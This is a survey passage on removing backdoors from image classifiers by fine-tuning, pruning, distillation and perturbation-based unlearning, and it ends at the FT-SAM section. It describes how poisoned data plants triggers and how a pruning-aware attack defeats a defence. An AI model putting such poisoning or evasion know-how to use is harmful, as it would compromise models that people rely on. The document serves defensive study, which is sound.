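# Removing neural network backdoors by fine-tuning and feature regularisation, without locating backdoor neurons

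## What a backdoor is and how its removal is measured

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The backdoored model handles ordinary inputs normally, but it gives the answer the attacker chose when an input carries a particular pattern or transformation, called the trigger. In image classification, the most common setting for this research, that answer is usually one fixed category, called the target class. Training is expensive, so many users download a finished model, pay someone else to train one, or train on data from strangers, and each of these gives an attacker a chance to plant a backdoor.

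A user who suspects a backdoor can throw the model away or try to repair it. The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which means training the network a little further on a small amount of trusted data. Fine-tuning alone often leaves the backdoor working, so researchers have developed defences that add constraints to the fine-tuning. These defences retrain the whole network without locating the parts that carry the backdoor.

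### How poisoned data creates a backdoor

An image classifier computes its answer in layers, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to it. The result is the neuron's activation. The network can be divided into two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer before the last, turns the image into a list of numbers called features, which respond to shapes, textures and the like. The linear classifier, which is the last layer, gives each class a score by taking a weighted sum of the features, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

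Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step against its gradient and repeats this thousands of times. When the loss is already close to zero, the gradient tends to be small too, so the weights hardly move. This is, in brief, why plain fine-tuning so often fails to remove a backdoor.

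Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that an attacker has to add little to this process to create a backdoor. Their network had to sort a dataset of 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to copies of some stop signs and labelled those copies as speed limits. Only the square distinguished the copies from the originals, which were still labelled as stop signs, so the network had to learn weights that respond to the square to lower the loss on both.

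The model misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a customer who checked only the average would have little reason to reject it. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs dropped further, from 88.3% to 82.9%. When the researchers stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

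In the same experiments, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons deep in the feature extractor that became active only when the trigger was present. A defender might hope to find and remove such neurons. They also found that the backdoor could survive retraining. When they kept the feature-extracting layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network and trained new final layers on clean Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

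The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker altered. Experiments on defences usually set it at 10%, far more than some attacks need. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports attacks on face-recognition systems trained on about 600,000 images. Around 50 poisoned pictures, each showing a face with the same pair of glasses, made the trigger work more than 90% of the time.

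### The attacks that recur in the experiments

Seven attacks come up again and again in work on removal.

- BadNets stamps a small fixed patch onto the image, for instance a white square in the lower right corner, and changes the label to the target class.
- Blended mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image. The triggered image is $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $x$ is the original, $k$ the attacker's picture and $\alpha$ the mixing ratio. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty drawing and a sheet of random noise.
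- SSBA, the sample-specific backdoor attack, uses an encoder network to hide a short string of text in each image, so the trigger is faint noise that differs from picture to picture. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, designed it against defences that search for one common pattern.
- Input-Aware also gives every image its own trigger, but one image's trigger has no effect on another. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, enforced this by training the classifier to give the correct label whenever image and trigger do not match.
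- WaNet adds nothing to the image and bends it slightly with a smooth warp. When Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, asked people to tell warped pictures from clean ones, they got 28% wrong, against less than 8% for each of four earlier attacks.
- SIG adds a faint ramp or sine wave, and only to images that already belong to the target class. The labels stay correct. It comes from Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*.
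- LC, the attack from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), keeps the labels correct too, but the attacker first spoils the target-class images so that their ordinary content is hard to classify. One way, which *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (2022) sets out, is to use a second network to find the small change to each image that raises the loss most.

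SIG and LC are clean-label attacks, meaning that the poisoned images keep their correct labels. Someone checking the training set can spot a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, but will probably miss a faint ripple across a correctly labelled one. The trigger has to appear often, because the network can classify correctly labelled images from their ordinary content. In their tests on handwritten digits, Barni and colleagues had to alter 20 to 40% of the target class, and success fell quickly below that. They also warned that if too many target-class images carry the signal, the network relies on it and stops learning what the class looks like. That is probably why SIG models in the defence literature start out with poor clean accuracy. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has ten classes of equal size, so a 10% poisoning rate means that every training image of the target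 class carries the signal.

WaNet and Input-Aware also differ from the other five attacks in requiring the attacker to control the training itself, not just add pictures to the data.

### What the defender has to work with

*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual setting. The defender has a trained model and a small clean tuning set, but doesn't know the trigger or the target class. The tuning set is too small to train a new network from scratch. Most experiments use 5% of the original training data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) also assumes that these images come from the same distribution as the original clean data, which may not hold for a defender who got the model from a stranger.

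Some other defences filter the data before training to try to discard the poisoned examples. Others train on untrusted data but change the procedure so that the model does not learn the backdoor. Both need the training set, which someone who downloaded a finished model does not have. Run-time detectors leave the backdoor in place and inspect each input for signs of a trigger.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% proposed methods that act after training, while 33% proposed methods that act during it. They think the field has its priorities wrong, because a defender who waits until after training acts only once the attack has succeeded. This criticism is fair for people who train their own models, but someone who has only the finished network can only act after training.

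Two kinds of defence repair a trained network. A neuron-locating defence identifies neurons or weights tied to the backdoor, then prunes, masks or resets them. A tuning defence retrains the network on the clean tuning set with an added constraint, without selecting suspect neurons.

### Measuring a purified model

Researchers judge the purified model, the network after the defence, mainly by four numbers. Write $h$ for the classifier, $x$ for a test image with true class $y$, $g(x)$ for the same image with the trigger, and $t$ for the target class. Three of the numbers are simple shares of test images:

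$$\text{ACC} = \text{share of all } x \text{ with } h(x) = y$$

$$\text{ASR} = \text{share of } x \text{ with } y \neq t \text{ for which } h(g(x)) = t$$

$$\text{R-ACC} = \text{share of } x \text{ with } y \neq t \text{ for which } h(g(x)) = y$$

Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class, and robust accuracy (R-ACC) is the share of triggered inputs that it still classifies correctly. Both ASR and R-ACC exclude images that already belong to the target class. If the target class is speed-limit signs, for example, classifying a triggered speed-limit sign as a speed-limit sign doesn't show whether the attack worked.

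A defence can always push ASR down by wrecking the network, so Zhu and colleagues introduced a fourth number, the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which sets the fall in ASR against the fall in clean accuracy:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta\text{ASR}) - \max(0, \Delta\text{ACC}) + 1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta\text{ASR}$ and $\Delta\text{ACC}$ are the drops from the backdoored model to the purified one. Take their own test of plain fine-tuning against Blended on CIFAR-10. After 100 passes through the clean tuning set, ACC had gone from 93.44% to 92.48% and ASR from 97.71% to 82.22%. The drops are 0.0096 and 0.1549, so

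$$\text{DER} = \frac{0.1549 - 0.0096 + 1}{2} \approx 0.573,$$

or 57.3%. That may look like a middling result, but a defence that changes nothing scores 50%. Fine-tuning gained about seven points on a scale that, in practice, starts halfway up.

DER also depends on the starting ASR, which limits the maximum score. One variant of BadNets makes the model predict the next class along instead of a single target class. On CIFAR-10 its starting ASR was only 74.42%, so even a perfect defence could not score above 87.2%. Averages over several attacks combine results with different maximum scores. The formula also weights a point of clean accuracy the same as a point of ASR, which few people running a real system would accept without thinking about it.

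The larger gap is that neither ASR nor DER measures whether the model classifies triggered inputs correctly. A model that no longer assigns a triggered image to the target class may still assign it to another wrong class. Wei and colleagues tested Fine-Pruning, a neuron-locating defence that removes neurons with little activity on clean images and then fine-tunes, on a CIFAR-10 model with the Input-Aware backdoor. ASR fell to 0.04% and ACC was 91.74%, for a DER of 99.11%. But R-ACC was only 44.54%, so the model still misclassified more than half of the triggered images, though it assigned almost none to the attacker's target class.

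They report a worse result for the same defence against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, with an ASR of 3.94%, a DER of 96.3% and an R-ACC of 2.38%. The trigger now rarely produces the attacker's chosen class, but the model still misclassifies almost every triggered input. Such a repair would be of little use for a stop-sign classifier. A low ASR also doesn't show whether the backdoor has been removed from the weights or is only dormant, a question researchers began to study seriously in 2024.

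### BackdoorBench as a common test bed

Most papers on tuning defences take their attacks and settings from one software package. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes its current form, which includes 20 attacks, 32 defences and 11,492 runs, each testing one attack against one defence. The runs cover four image datasets (CIFAR-10, the related CIFAR-100, the German traffic-sign set GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet), four network architectures and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. The tuning papers most often use PreAct-ResNet18, a medium-sized convolutional network that reaches 93.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet when trained on clean data.

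Across the runs, most defences remove BadNets easily, but Blended, which is almost as old, still resists most of them on all four datasets. DER scores drop markedly on Tiny ImageNet. The share of triggered images classified as neither the target class nor the correct one grows with the number of classes. Wu and colleagues suggest that more candidate classes make the correct label harder to recover. Low clean accuracy must explain part of this on Tiny ImageNet, but not on GTSRB, where clean networks are about 98% accurate and the share is still larger than on CIFAR-10.

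On CIFAR-10, ASR after plain fine-tuning first rises with the poisoning rate and then falls sharply, so testing only at a 10% rate can make the method look more effective than it is.

The evidence is still uneven despite the shared package. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defence papers test on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about a fifth on the much larger ImageNet-1K. They also found that papers rarely test clean-label attacks or attackers who know which defence they face. Results can differ widely even when the reported settings are the same. Zhu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues, two teams with members in common, both followed BackdoorBench's configuration and ran Fine-Pruning against Blended on CIFAR-10, with PreAct-ResNet18, 10% poisoning and 5% clean data. Zhu and colleagues measured an ASR of 8.32% afterwards, while Wei and colleagues measured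 99.26%. Comparisons between defences are therefore much more reliable within one paper than across papers.

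## 2018 to 2022: pruning suspect neurons and the first tuning defences

Gu and colleagues had found neurons that respond only to the trigger. These were an obvious target for repair, but a defender who doesn't have the trigger must identify them using only clean images. Researchers tried several ways of doing this between 2018 and 2022. From 2021, some stopped looking for the neurons and retrained the whole network instead.

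### Fine-Pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reasoned that a neuron that responds only to the trigger should barely activate on clean inputs. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activation, and prunes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, by removing their outputs from the network. The defender stops when clean accuracy drops below a level chosen in advance. In a convolutional network, a "neuron" is usually a whole channel, the grid of activations produced by sliding one small filter across the layer's input.

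The pruning tests used a face recogniser with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger, a spoken-digit recogniser with a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector with a Post-it note. Pruning the last convolutional layer had no effect at first, because the least active neurons, which were removed first, responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Further pruning disabled the backdoor before it reduced clean accuracy. When pruning stopped at a 4% drop in clean accuracy, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

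The backdoor failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned, depending on the network. A defender can't measure the attack success rate without the trigger, so they can't tell when they have pruned enough. They have to choose a stopping point based on clean accuracy, and may stop before the backdoor is removed.

Liu and colleagues then defeated their own pruning defence with a "pruning-aware" attack. The attacker trains a network on clean data, prunes the least active neurons, and trains the remaining ones on poisoned data, so that the same neurons handle clean and triggered inputs. The attacker then puts the pruned neurons back, adjusted so that they stay inactive. A defender who starts by pruning the least active neurons removes only these restored neurons. On the face recognition network, the backdoor kept working until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

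Fine-tuning helps against a pruning-aware attack, though it can fail on an ordinary backdoor. A typical neuron outputs $\max(0,\, w \cdot a + b)$, where $a$ holds the previous layer's activations, $w$ the neuron's weights and $b$ a constant called the bias. If the output is zero on every clean image, a small change to $w$ leaves it at zero, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning never changes the neuron. In a pruning-aware attack, clean images activate the backdoor neurons, so fine-tuning can change them. Fine-Pruning therefore prunes first and fine-tunes afterwards.

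| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The percentages are attack success rates. For traffic signs, where any wrong answer counts as a success, they are the share of the network's accuracy that the trigger removes.

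Fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary face backdoor completely, which does not follow from the zero-gradient argument. Either some backdoor neurons were slightly active on clean faces, or changes elsewhere in the network outweighed their effect. Liu and colleagues gave no guarantee for the combined method, noting that an attacker might find starting weights from which fine-tuning reaches nearby weights that keep the backdoor.

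### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for neurons that were sensitive to changes in their weights, rather than inactive neurons. They scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down within a fixed limit, choosing the changes that most increased the loss on clean images. Under the same limit, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network. In most of those errors, the network predicted the target class, although none of the images carried the trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to backdoor neurons, whose output is close to zero on clean images until the right change to their weights activates them.

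Their defence, ANP, gives every neuron a mask between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. A mask of 1 keeps the neuron and a mask of 0 prunes it. ANP learns the masks by solving

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[ \alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\, \xi \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta) \odot w,\, (1+\xi) \odot b\big) \Big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the clean tuning set, $n$ the number of neurons, $m$ the list of masks, and $w$ and $b$ the network's weights and biases. The symbol $\odot$ means that each neuron's weights or bias are multiplied by that neuron's entry. The perturbations $\delta$ and $\xi$ can be no larger than $\epsilon$.

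The first term keeps the masked network accurate on clean images. The inner maximisation finds the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the masks to keep that increase small. If perturbing a neuron raises the loss sharply, lowering its mask reduces the increase. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

In practice, the program starts each round with a random perturbation, moves it one step in the direction that raises the loss, and then moves the masks one step in the direction that lowers the whole objective. Wu and Wang ran 2,000 rounds with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$, then pruned every neuron whose mask was below 0.2, without any fine-tuning. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so the method has few numbers to learn and can work with little data.

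Using 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from about 98% to just over 1% across six attacks (BadNets, Blended, SIG, LC and two versions of Input-Aware). Clean accuracy dropped by 1.47 points. Fine-Pruning left Blended with an ASR of 65.39%. Plain fine-tuning with a large learning rate came close to ANP on average ASR but lost about seven points of clean accuracy.

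Averages over classes can hide damage, though. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a case on CIFAR-100 where ANP lowered accuracy by 1.91 points overall but by 52 points on the target class. The paper still uses Fine-Pruning, ANP, NAD and I-BAU as baselines.

Wu and Wang describe ANP as insensitive to its settings, although their results against Blended varied widely with $\epsilon$ and the number of steps used to build the perturbation. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, ASR ended at 0.46% with one step but 31.34% with ten, because the ten steps made too many ordinary neurons look sensitive. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, ASR ended at 65.19% with one step and 0.90% with ten. Against BadNets, ANP worked for $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.6.

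Clean accuracy did not reveal this. It stayed between 92.7% and 94.3% in all eight combinations they tried, and was highest in the run that left ASR at 31.34%. They suggest tuning the settings on a known attack, such as BadNets, and reusing them against unknown attacks. This worked for $\alpha$ on Blended, but it assumes that the unknown attack behaves like the known one.

### Trigger-activated change

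Quietness and sensitivity are both indirect signs of what the defender really wants to know, which is how much the trigger changes each neuron. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, gave this quantity a name, trigger-activated change (TAC), and a definition:

$$\text{TAC}_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big\| F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(g(x)) \big\|_2$$

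$F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the output of channel $k$ in layer $l$ for image $x$, and $g(x)$ is again the triggered copy. The formula averages the distance between the channel's outputs for $x$ and $g(x)$ over a set of test images $D$. A high value means the trigger affects the channel strongly.

TAC requires $g(x)$, which a defender who has only the network and clean images can't compute. Researchers who planted the backdoor can compute it, so they can use TAC to study backdoors, but a neuron-locating defence has to replace TAC with something the defender can measure. Fine-Pruning uses low activation on clean inputs, and ANP uses the effect of weight changes on the loss.

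Zheng and colleagues proposed a substitute that needs no images. A channel that detects a small trigger must respond strongly to a small change in the input, so they considered the largest possible ratio of change in a channel's output to change in the input, called the Lipschitz constant. Its exact value is hard to compute for a deep network, but the weights give an upper bound. Earlier layers contribute the same factor to the bound of every channel in a layer, so channels within a layer can be compared by $\sigma(W_k)$, the most that channel $k$'s own weights can stretch an input.

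Their method, Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP), prunes a channel when

$$\sigma(W_k) > \mu + u\,s$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\sigma(W_k)$ across the layer, and $u$ is a number the defender picks. It took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, average ASR fell from 98.72% to 2.81%, with a loss of 0.67 points of clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet it fell from 97.47% to 1.89%, for 1.04 points.

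The direct evidence that large weights correlate with TAC is limited to one CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, where most channels with extreme TAC also had extreme bounds. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) argue that the substitutes for TAC used by Fine-Pruning, ANP, CLP and newer methods such as RNP often match it poorly. In their comparisons, each of these methods left some backdoors working.

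Even a good substitute only ranks the neurons, so the defender still has to choose a threshold for pruning. Wu and Wang found that mask thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5 suited four architectures with BadNets backdoors. For CLP, values of $u$ between 3 and 4 generally worked well, but the best value for the VGG-16 architecture was about 9, which failed on the others. Later researchers criticised this dependence on a threshold, as well as the more basic assumption that the backdoor sits in a few neurons which the network can do without. The pruning-aware attack had already shown in 2018 that an attacker can make this assumption false.

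### Neural Attention Distillation

The assumption may fail even when the attacker does nothing to break it. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) ran Fine-Pruning on a small network, WRN-16-1, and the average ASR was still 67.00% afterwards. More clean data barely helped. They suspect that the last convolutional layer has so few neurons that the backdoor and ordinary classification share them, so pruning the backdoor neurons would also damage classification.

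Their own method, NAD, selects no neurons and changes the weights throughout the network. It adapts knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. NAD makes its own teacher:

1. The defender copies the backdoored network and fine-tunes the copy on the clean tuning set. This copy becomes the teacher, and its weights then stay fixed.
2. The original backdoored network becomes the student. The defender feeds each clean image to both networks.
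3. At several depths, the program computes an attention map for each network and trains the student to match the teacher's maps while also classifying the image correctly.

An attention map shows where in the image a layer responds most. A convolutional layer produces $C$ channels, each a grid of activations, and NAD squares them and adds them up across channels:

$$A(F^l) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i^l|^2$$

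Squaring gives strong responses more weight. When Li and colleagues fed a BadNets-triggered image to a backdoored network, the maps concentrated on the corner with the patch. The training loss for the student is

$$L_{\text{total}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ L_{\text{CE}}(F_S(x), y) + \beta \sum_{l} \left\| \frac{A(F_T^l)}{\|A(F_T^l)\|_2} - \frac{A(F_S^l)}{\|A(F_S^l)\|_2} \right\|_2 \right]$$

The subscripts $T$ and $S$ stand for teacher and student, and the average runs over the clean tuning set. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss. Dividing each map by its own size makes the comparison depend on where the layer responds rather than how strongly overall. $\beta$ sets the weight of the matching term.

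The teacher is itself a backdoored network that fine-tuning has only partly repaired. Li and colleagues argue that the method still works because fine-tuning has already weakened the teacher's response to the trigger, and because summing the channels lets the training signal reach backdoor neurons even when clean images do not activate them. The second reason can hold only for neurons that respond at least faintly to clean images, since when a neuron's output is exactly zero, the derivative of its square is also zero. If training runs too long, the student eventually fits itself to the partly repaired teacher, so Li and colleagues recommend stopping early, for example after five passes through the data.

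Li and colleagues tested NAD against six attacks, five on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB, using clean data equal to 5% of the training set. NAD reduced average ASR from 99.04% to 7.22%, compared with 37.36% for plain fine-tuning, and lowered clean accuracy by 2.66 percentage points. After NAD, ASR remained highest, at 19.63%, for the Trojan attack, which designs its trigger to excite chosen neurons. With 1% clean data, NAD reduced average ASR only to 35.93%.

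They also trained teachers from scratch on the 5% clean set, so that the teachers had no exposure to poisoned data. These reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack to between 2.95% and 4.68%, but the teachers were only 61 to 65% accurate and lowered the student's accuracy from 85.65% to below 80%. A fine-tuned copy of the backdoored network was the better teacher overall, because it had kept most of what the network had learned about ordinary images.

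The main weakness of these tests is that Li and colleagues set $\beta$ separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. They suggest raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. A defender could do this, but they didn't get their headline results this way. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that NAD still left a noticeable ASR and reduced accuracy. Their successor to NAD also makes the student match the relations between attention maps. In the best case they report, it reduces ASR by 94.85% relative to NAD.

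### I-BAU: training against one perturbation

NAD makes no attempt to find out what the trigger does. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, searched for a change to the image that behaves like a trigger and trained the network to ignore it. Their method, Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU), aims to solve

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\|\delta\| \le C_\delta} H(\delta, \theta), \qquad H(\delta, \theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

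Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, the $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $n$ clean images and their correct labels, and $\delta$ is a pattern of pixel changes no larger than $C_\delta$. The inner maximisation searches for the $\delta$ that causes the most errors, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that still classify the images correctly. I-BAU adds the same $\delta$ to every image, like a fixed trigger, whereas ordinary adversarial training computes a different perturbation for each image. The defender does not need to know the target class, because the search for $\delta$ only pushes the network's output away from the correct label.

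The obvious procedure is to alternate between finding a good perturbation $\delta$ and updating the weights with $\delta$ held fixed. When Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times, using an existing method to find $\delta$, ASR fell slowly and erratically and differed widely between runs. Holding $\delta$ fixed is justified only if it is the worst perturbation and the loss is convex, and neither condition holds for a neural network.

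I-BAU instead takes into account that the best $\delta$ shifts when the weights change. Write it as $\delta(\theta)$, and let $\psi(\theta) = H(\delta(\theta), \theta)$ be the loss that results. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla \psi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta H + \big(\nabla \delta(\theta)\big)^{\top} \nabla_\delta H$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient with $\delta$ held fixed. The second is the indirect effect of the weights on the loss through $\delta$. Their sum is the hypergradient. $\nabla_\delta H$ is easy to compute, but $\nabla \delta(\theta)$ is not, because $\delta$ is found by a search and has no explicit formula.

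The word "implicit" refers to the way around this. If the search has converged, then $\nabla_\delta H = 0$. This has to stay true as the weights move, so its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is zero as well:

$$\nabla^2_{\delta\delta} H \; \nabla \delta(\theta) + \nabla^2_{\delta\theta} H = 0 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \nabla \delta(\theta) = -\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta} H\big)^{-1} \nabla^2_{\delta\theta} H$$

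I-BAU uses an iterative solver, usually for five iterations, to approximate the product it needs without building or inverting these large matrices. Each round of I-BAU starts with $\delta$ at zero, moves it several steps towards higher loss, approximates the indirect effect, and then moves the weights against the combined gradient.

The formula for $\nabla \delta(\theta)$ in this derivation is exact only where $\nabla_\delta H = 0$, and there the second term of the hypergradient disappears, so the correction matters only where it is an approximation. Zeng and colleagues defend the approximation by pointing to other optimisation methods that tolerate inaccurate second derivatives, and they prove convergence by assuming convexity, which real networks lack. The practical evidence is better. In repeated runs against BadNets, ASR fell quickly, often after a single round, and far more smoothly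 than under the alternating procedure.

I-BAU was tested on a small convolutional network with 20% poisoning and 5,000 clean images, twice the usual amount for CIFAR-10. Against seven single-target triggers on CIFAR-10, it reduced ASR to between 3.42% and 18.30% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 to 2.5 points. On GTSRB, the final ASR was at most 5.11%. When one CIFAR-10 network contained seven triggers with seven different target classes, I-BAU reduced average ASR from 98.37% to 12.96%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.96% to 77.44%. With only 100 clean images, it reduced the ASR of one Trojan backdoor to 4.00% and lowered accuracy by eight points.

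Zeng and colleagues count an ASR near 10% on CIFAR-10 as success, because random guessing among ten classes would pick the target class that often. This threshold is generous for a repaired network with 83% accuracy, which would assign only about 2% of the other images to any given wrong class if the trigger had no effect. Several of these backdoors were probably only weakened.

The I-BAU paper's comparison with other defences also needs some care. On CIFAR-10, it reports I-BAU's results at the point where clean accuracy had dropped to about that of the most effective rival, but a real defender would not know which rival that was. On GTSRB, the NAD tests used that method's default image processing, which includes mirror flips. Flipping a traffic sign can change its meaning, and NAD's clean accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%. This result is a fair warning about using NAD without adapting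 it, but it is weak evidence of how well NAD could have done.

Later work most directly challenged the assumption of a single shared perturbation $\delta$. This assumption suits a fixed patch but not WaNet, which warps the image, or Input-Aware, which gives every image its own trigger. Zeng and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network with each of these backdoors. ASR fell from 99.62% to 10.80% on WaNet and from 99.20% to 9.58% on Input-Aware, while clean accuracy fell by 1.5 and 0.8 points. One shared perturbation can therefore weaken a backdoor that has no shared trigger, although for WaNet they used a much smaller learning rate than in the main experiments. In 2023 Wei and colleagues removed the restriction in their unlearning method, SAU, which searches for a separate perturbation for each image.

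## Early 2023: fine-tuning against weight perturbations (FT-SAM)

Zhu and colleagues introduced FT-SAM in 2023. Unlike I-BAU, which searches for a harmful change to the images, FT-SAM searches for a harmful change to the weights and trains the network to classify clean images correctly despite it. It fine-tunes the network with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that other researchers had designed to make ordinary networks more accurate. Zhu and colleagues chose this method after studying why plain fine-tuning leaves so many backdoors working.

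### Why plain fine-tuning hardly moves the weights

The test case was the Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10, where 100 epochs (passes through the clean tuning set) of plain fine-tuning on 5% clean data had left ASR at 82.22%.

They then plotted the fine-tuned network's features for the test images in two dimensions using t-SNE, which puts images with similar features close together. The triggered images still formed a separate cluster. Next they compared the weight norms (the square root of the sum of squared weights) of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer before and after fine-tuning, and most had hardly changed. Last, they measured each neuron's gradient on the first batch of 256 clean images. All the gradients were very small, and neurons with a high trigger-activated change (TAC) had no larger gradients than the rest. Fine-tuning therefore changed the whole network very little,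 and changed the backdoor neurons no more than the others.

Zhu and colleagues explain this by the network's good fit to the clean images, which kept the loss low from the start.

They examined only one attack this closely, but their results for the clean-label attacks, SIG and LC, support the explanation. At a 10% poisoning rate, the backdoored models start at only about 84.5% clean accuracy, so fine-tuning has a lot to correct, and it cuts ASR to 5.74% for SIG and 10.76% for LC. At a 5% rate, clean accuracy starts above 93%, and ASR after fine-tuning is still 92.41% for SIG and 96.29% for LC. In these two cases at least, the backdoor survives fine-tuning better when the model already fits clean data well.

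A good fit to the clean data can't fully explain why plain fine-tuning fails on some backdoors. The BadNets and WaNet models also start at about 92% clean accuracy or a little more, yet plain fine-tuning cuts the attack success rate below 2% for both. Evidently, very small weight changes are enough to remove some backdoors.

*Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) compares different kinds of clean data across several defences. Data from the same distribution as the training set preserves accuracy but is less effective at removing backdoors. This is consistent with the network having little left to learn from familiar images.

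### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Two networks can have the same training loss and still differ in how fast the loss rises when their weights move slightly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, measure this sharpness as

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon) - L(w)$$

Here $w$ is the list of all the network's weights, $L$ the training loss, $\epsilon$ a perturbation of the weights, and $\rho$ the largest length the perturbation may have. Networks whose loss stays low all around them, in what researchers call a flat region, tend to do better on new data. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) therefore looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

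$$\min_{w} \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon)$$

An exact search for the worst perturbation would take too long. SAM treats the loss near $w$ as a straight slope, $L(w+\epsilon) \approx L(w) + \epsilon^{\top} g$, where $g$ is the gradient at $w$. Of all perturbations of length $\rho$, the one that points along the gradient raises this approximation most, so

$$\epsilon = \rho\, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

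The program computes a second gradient at $w + \epsilon$ and uses it to update the original weights $w$. Because $\epsilon$ also depends on $w$, an exact derivative would include this indirect effect, as I-BAU's hypergradient does. Foret and colleagues leave it out to save time. When they included it in an early experiment, they were surprised to get worse results.

SAM improved ordinary image classifiers noticeably. The error of one wide network on CIFAR-10 fell from 2.2% to 1.6%.

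SAM is interesting for backdoor removal because it divides the gradient $g$ by its norm $\|g\|_2$. Plain fine-tuning takes a tiny step when the gradient is tiny. SAM's perturbation has length $\rho$ however small the gradient is, and it moves the weights to a point where the network usually fits the clean images less well. The gradient there is larger, so the update changes the weights more.

### The FT-SAM update

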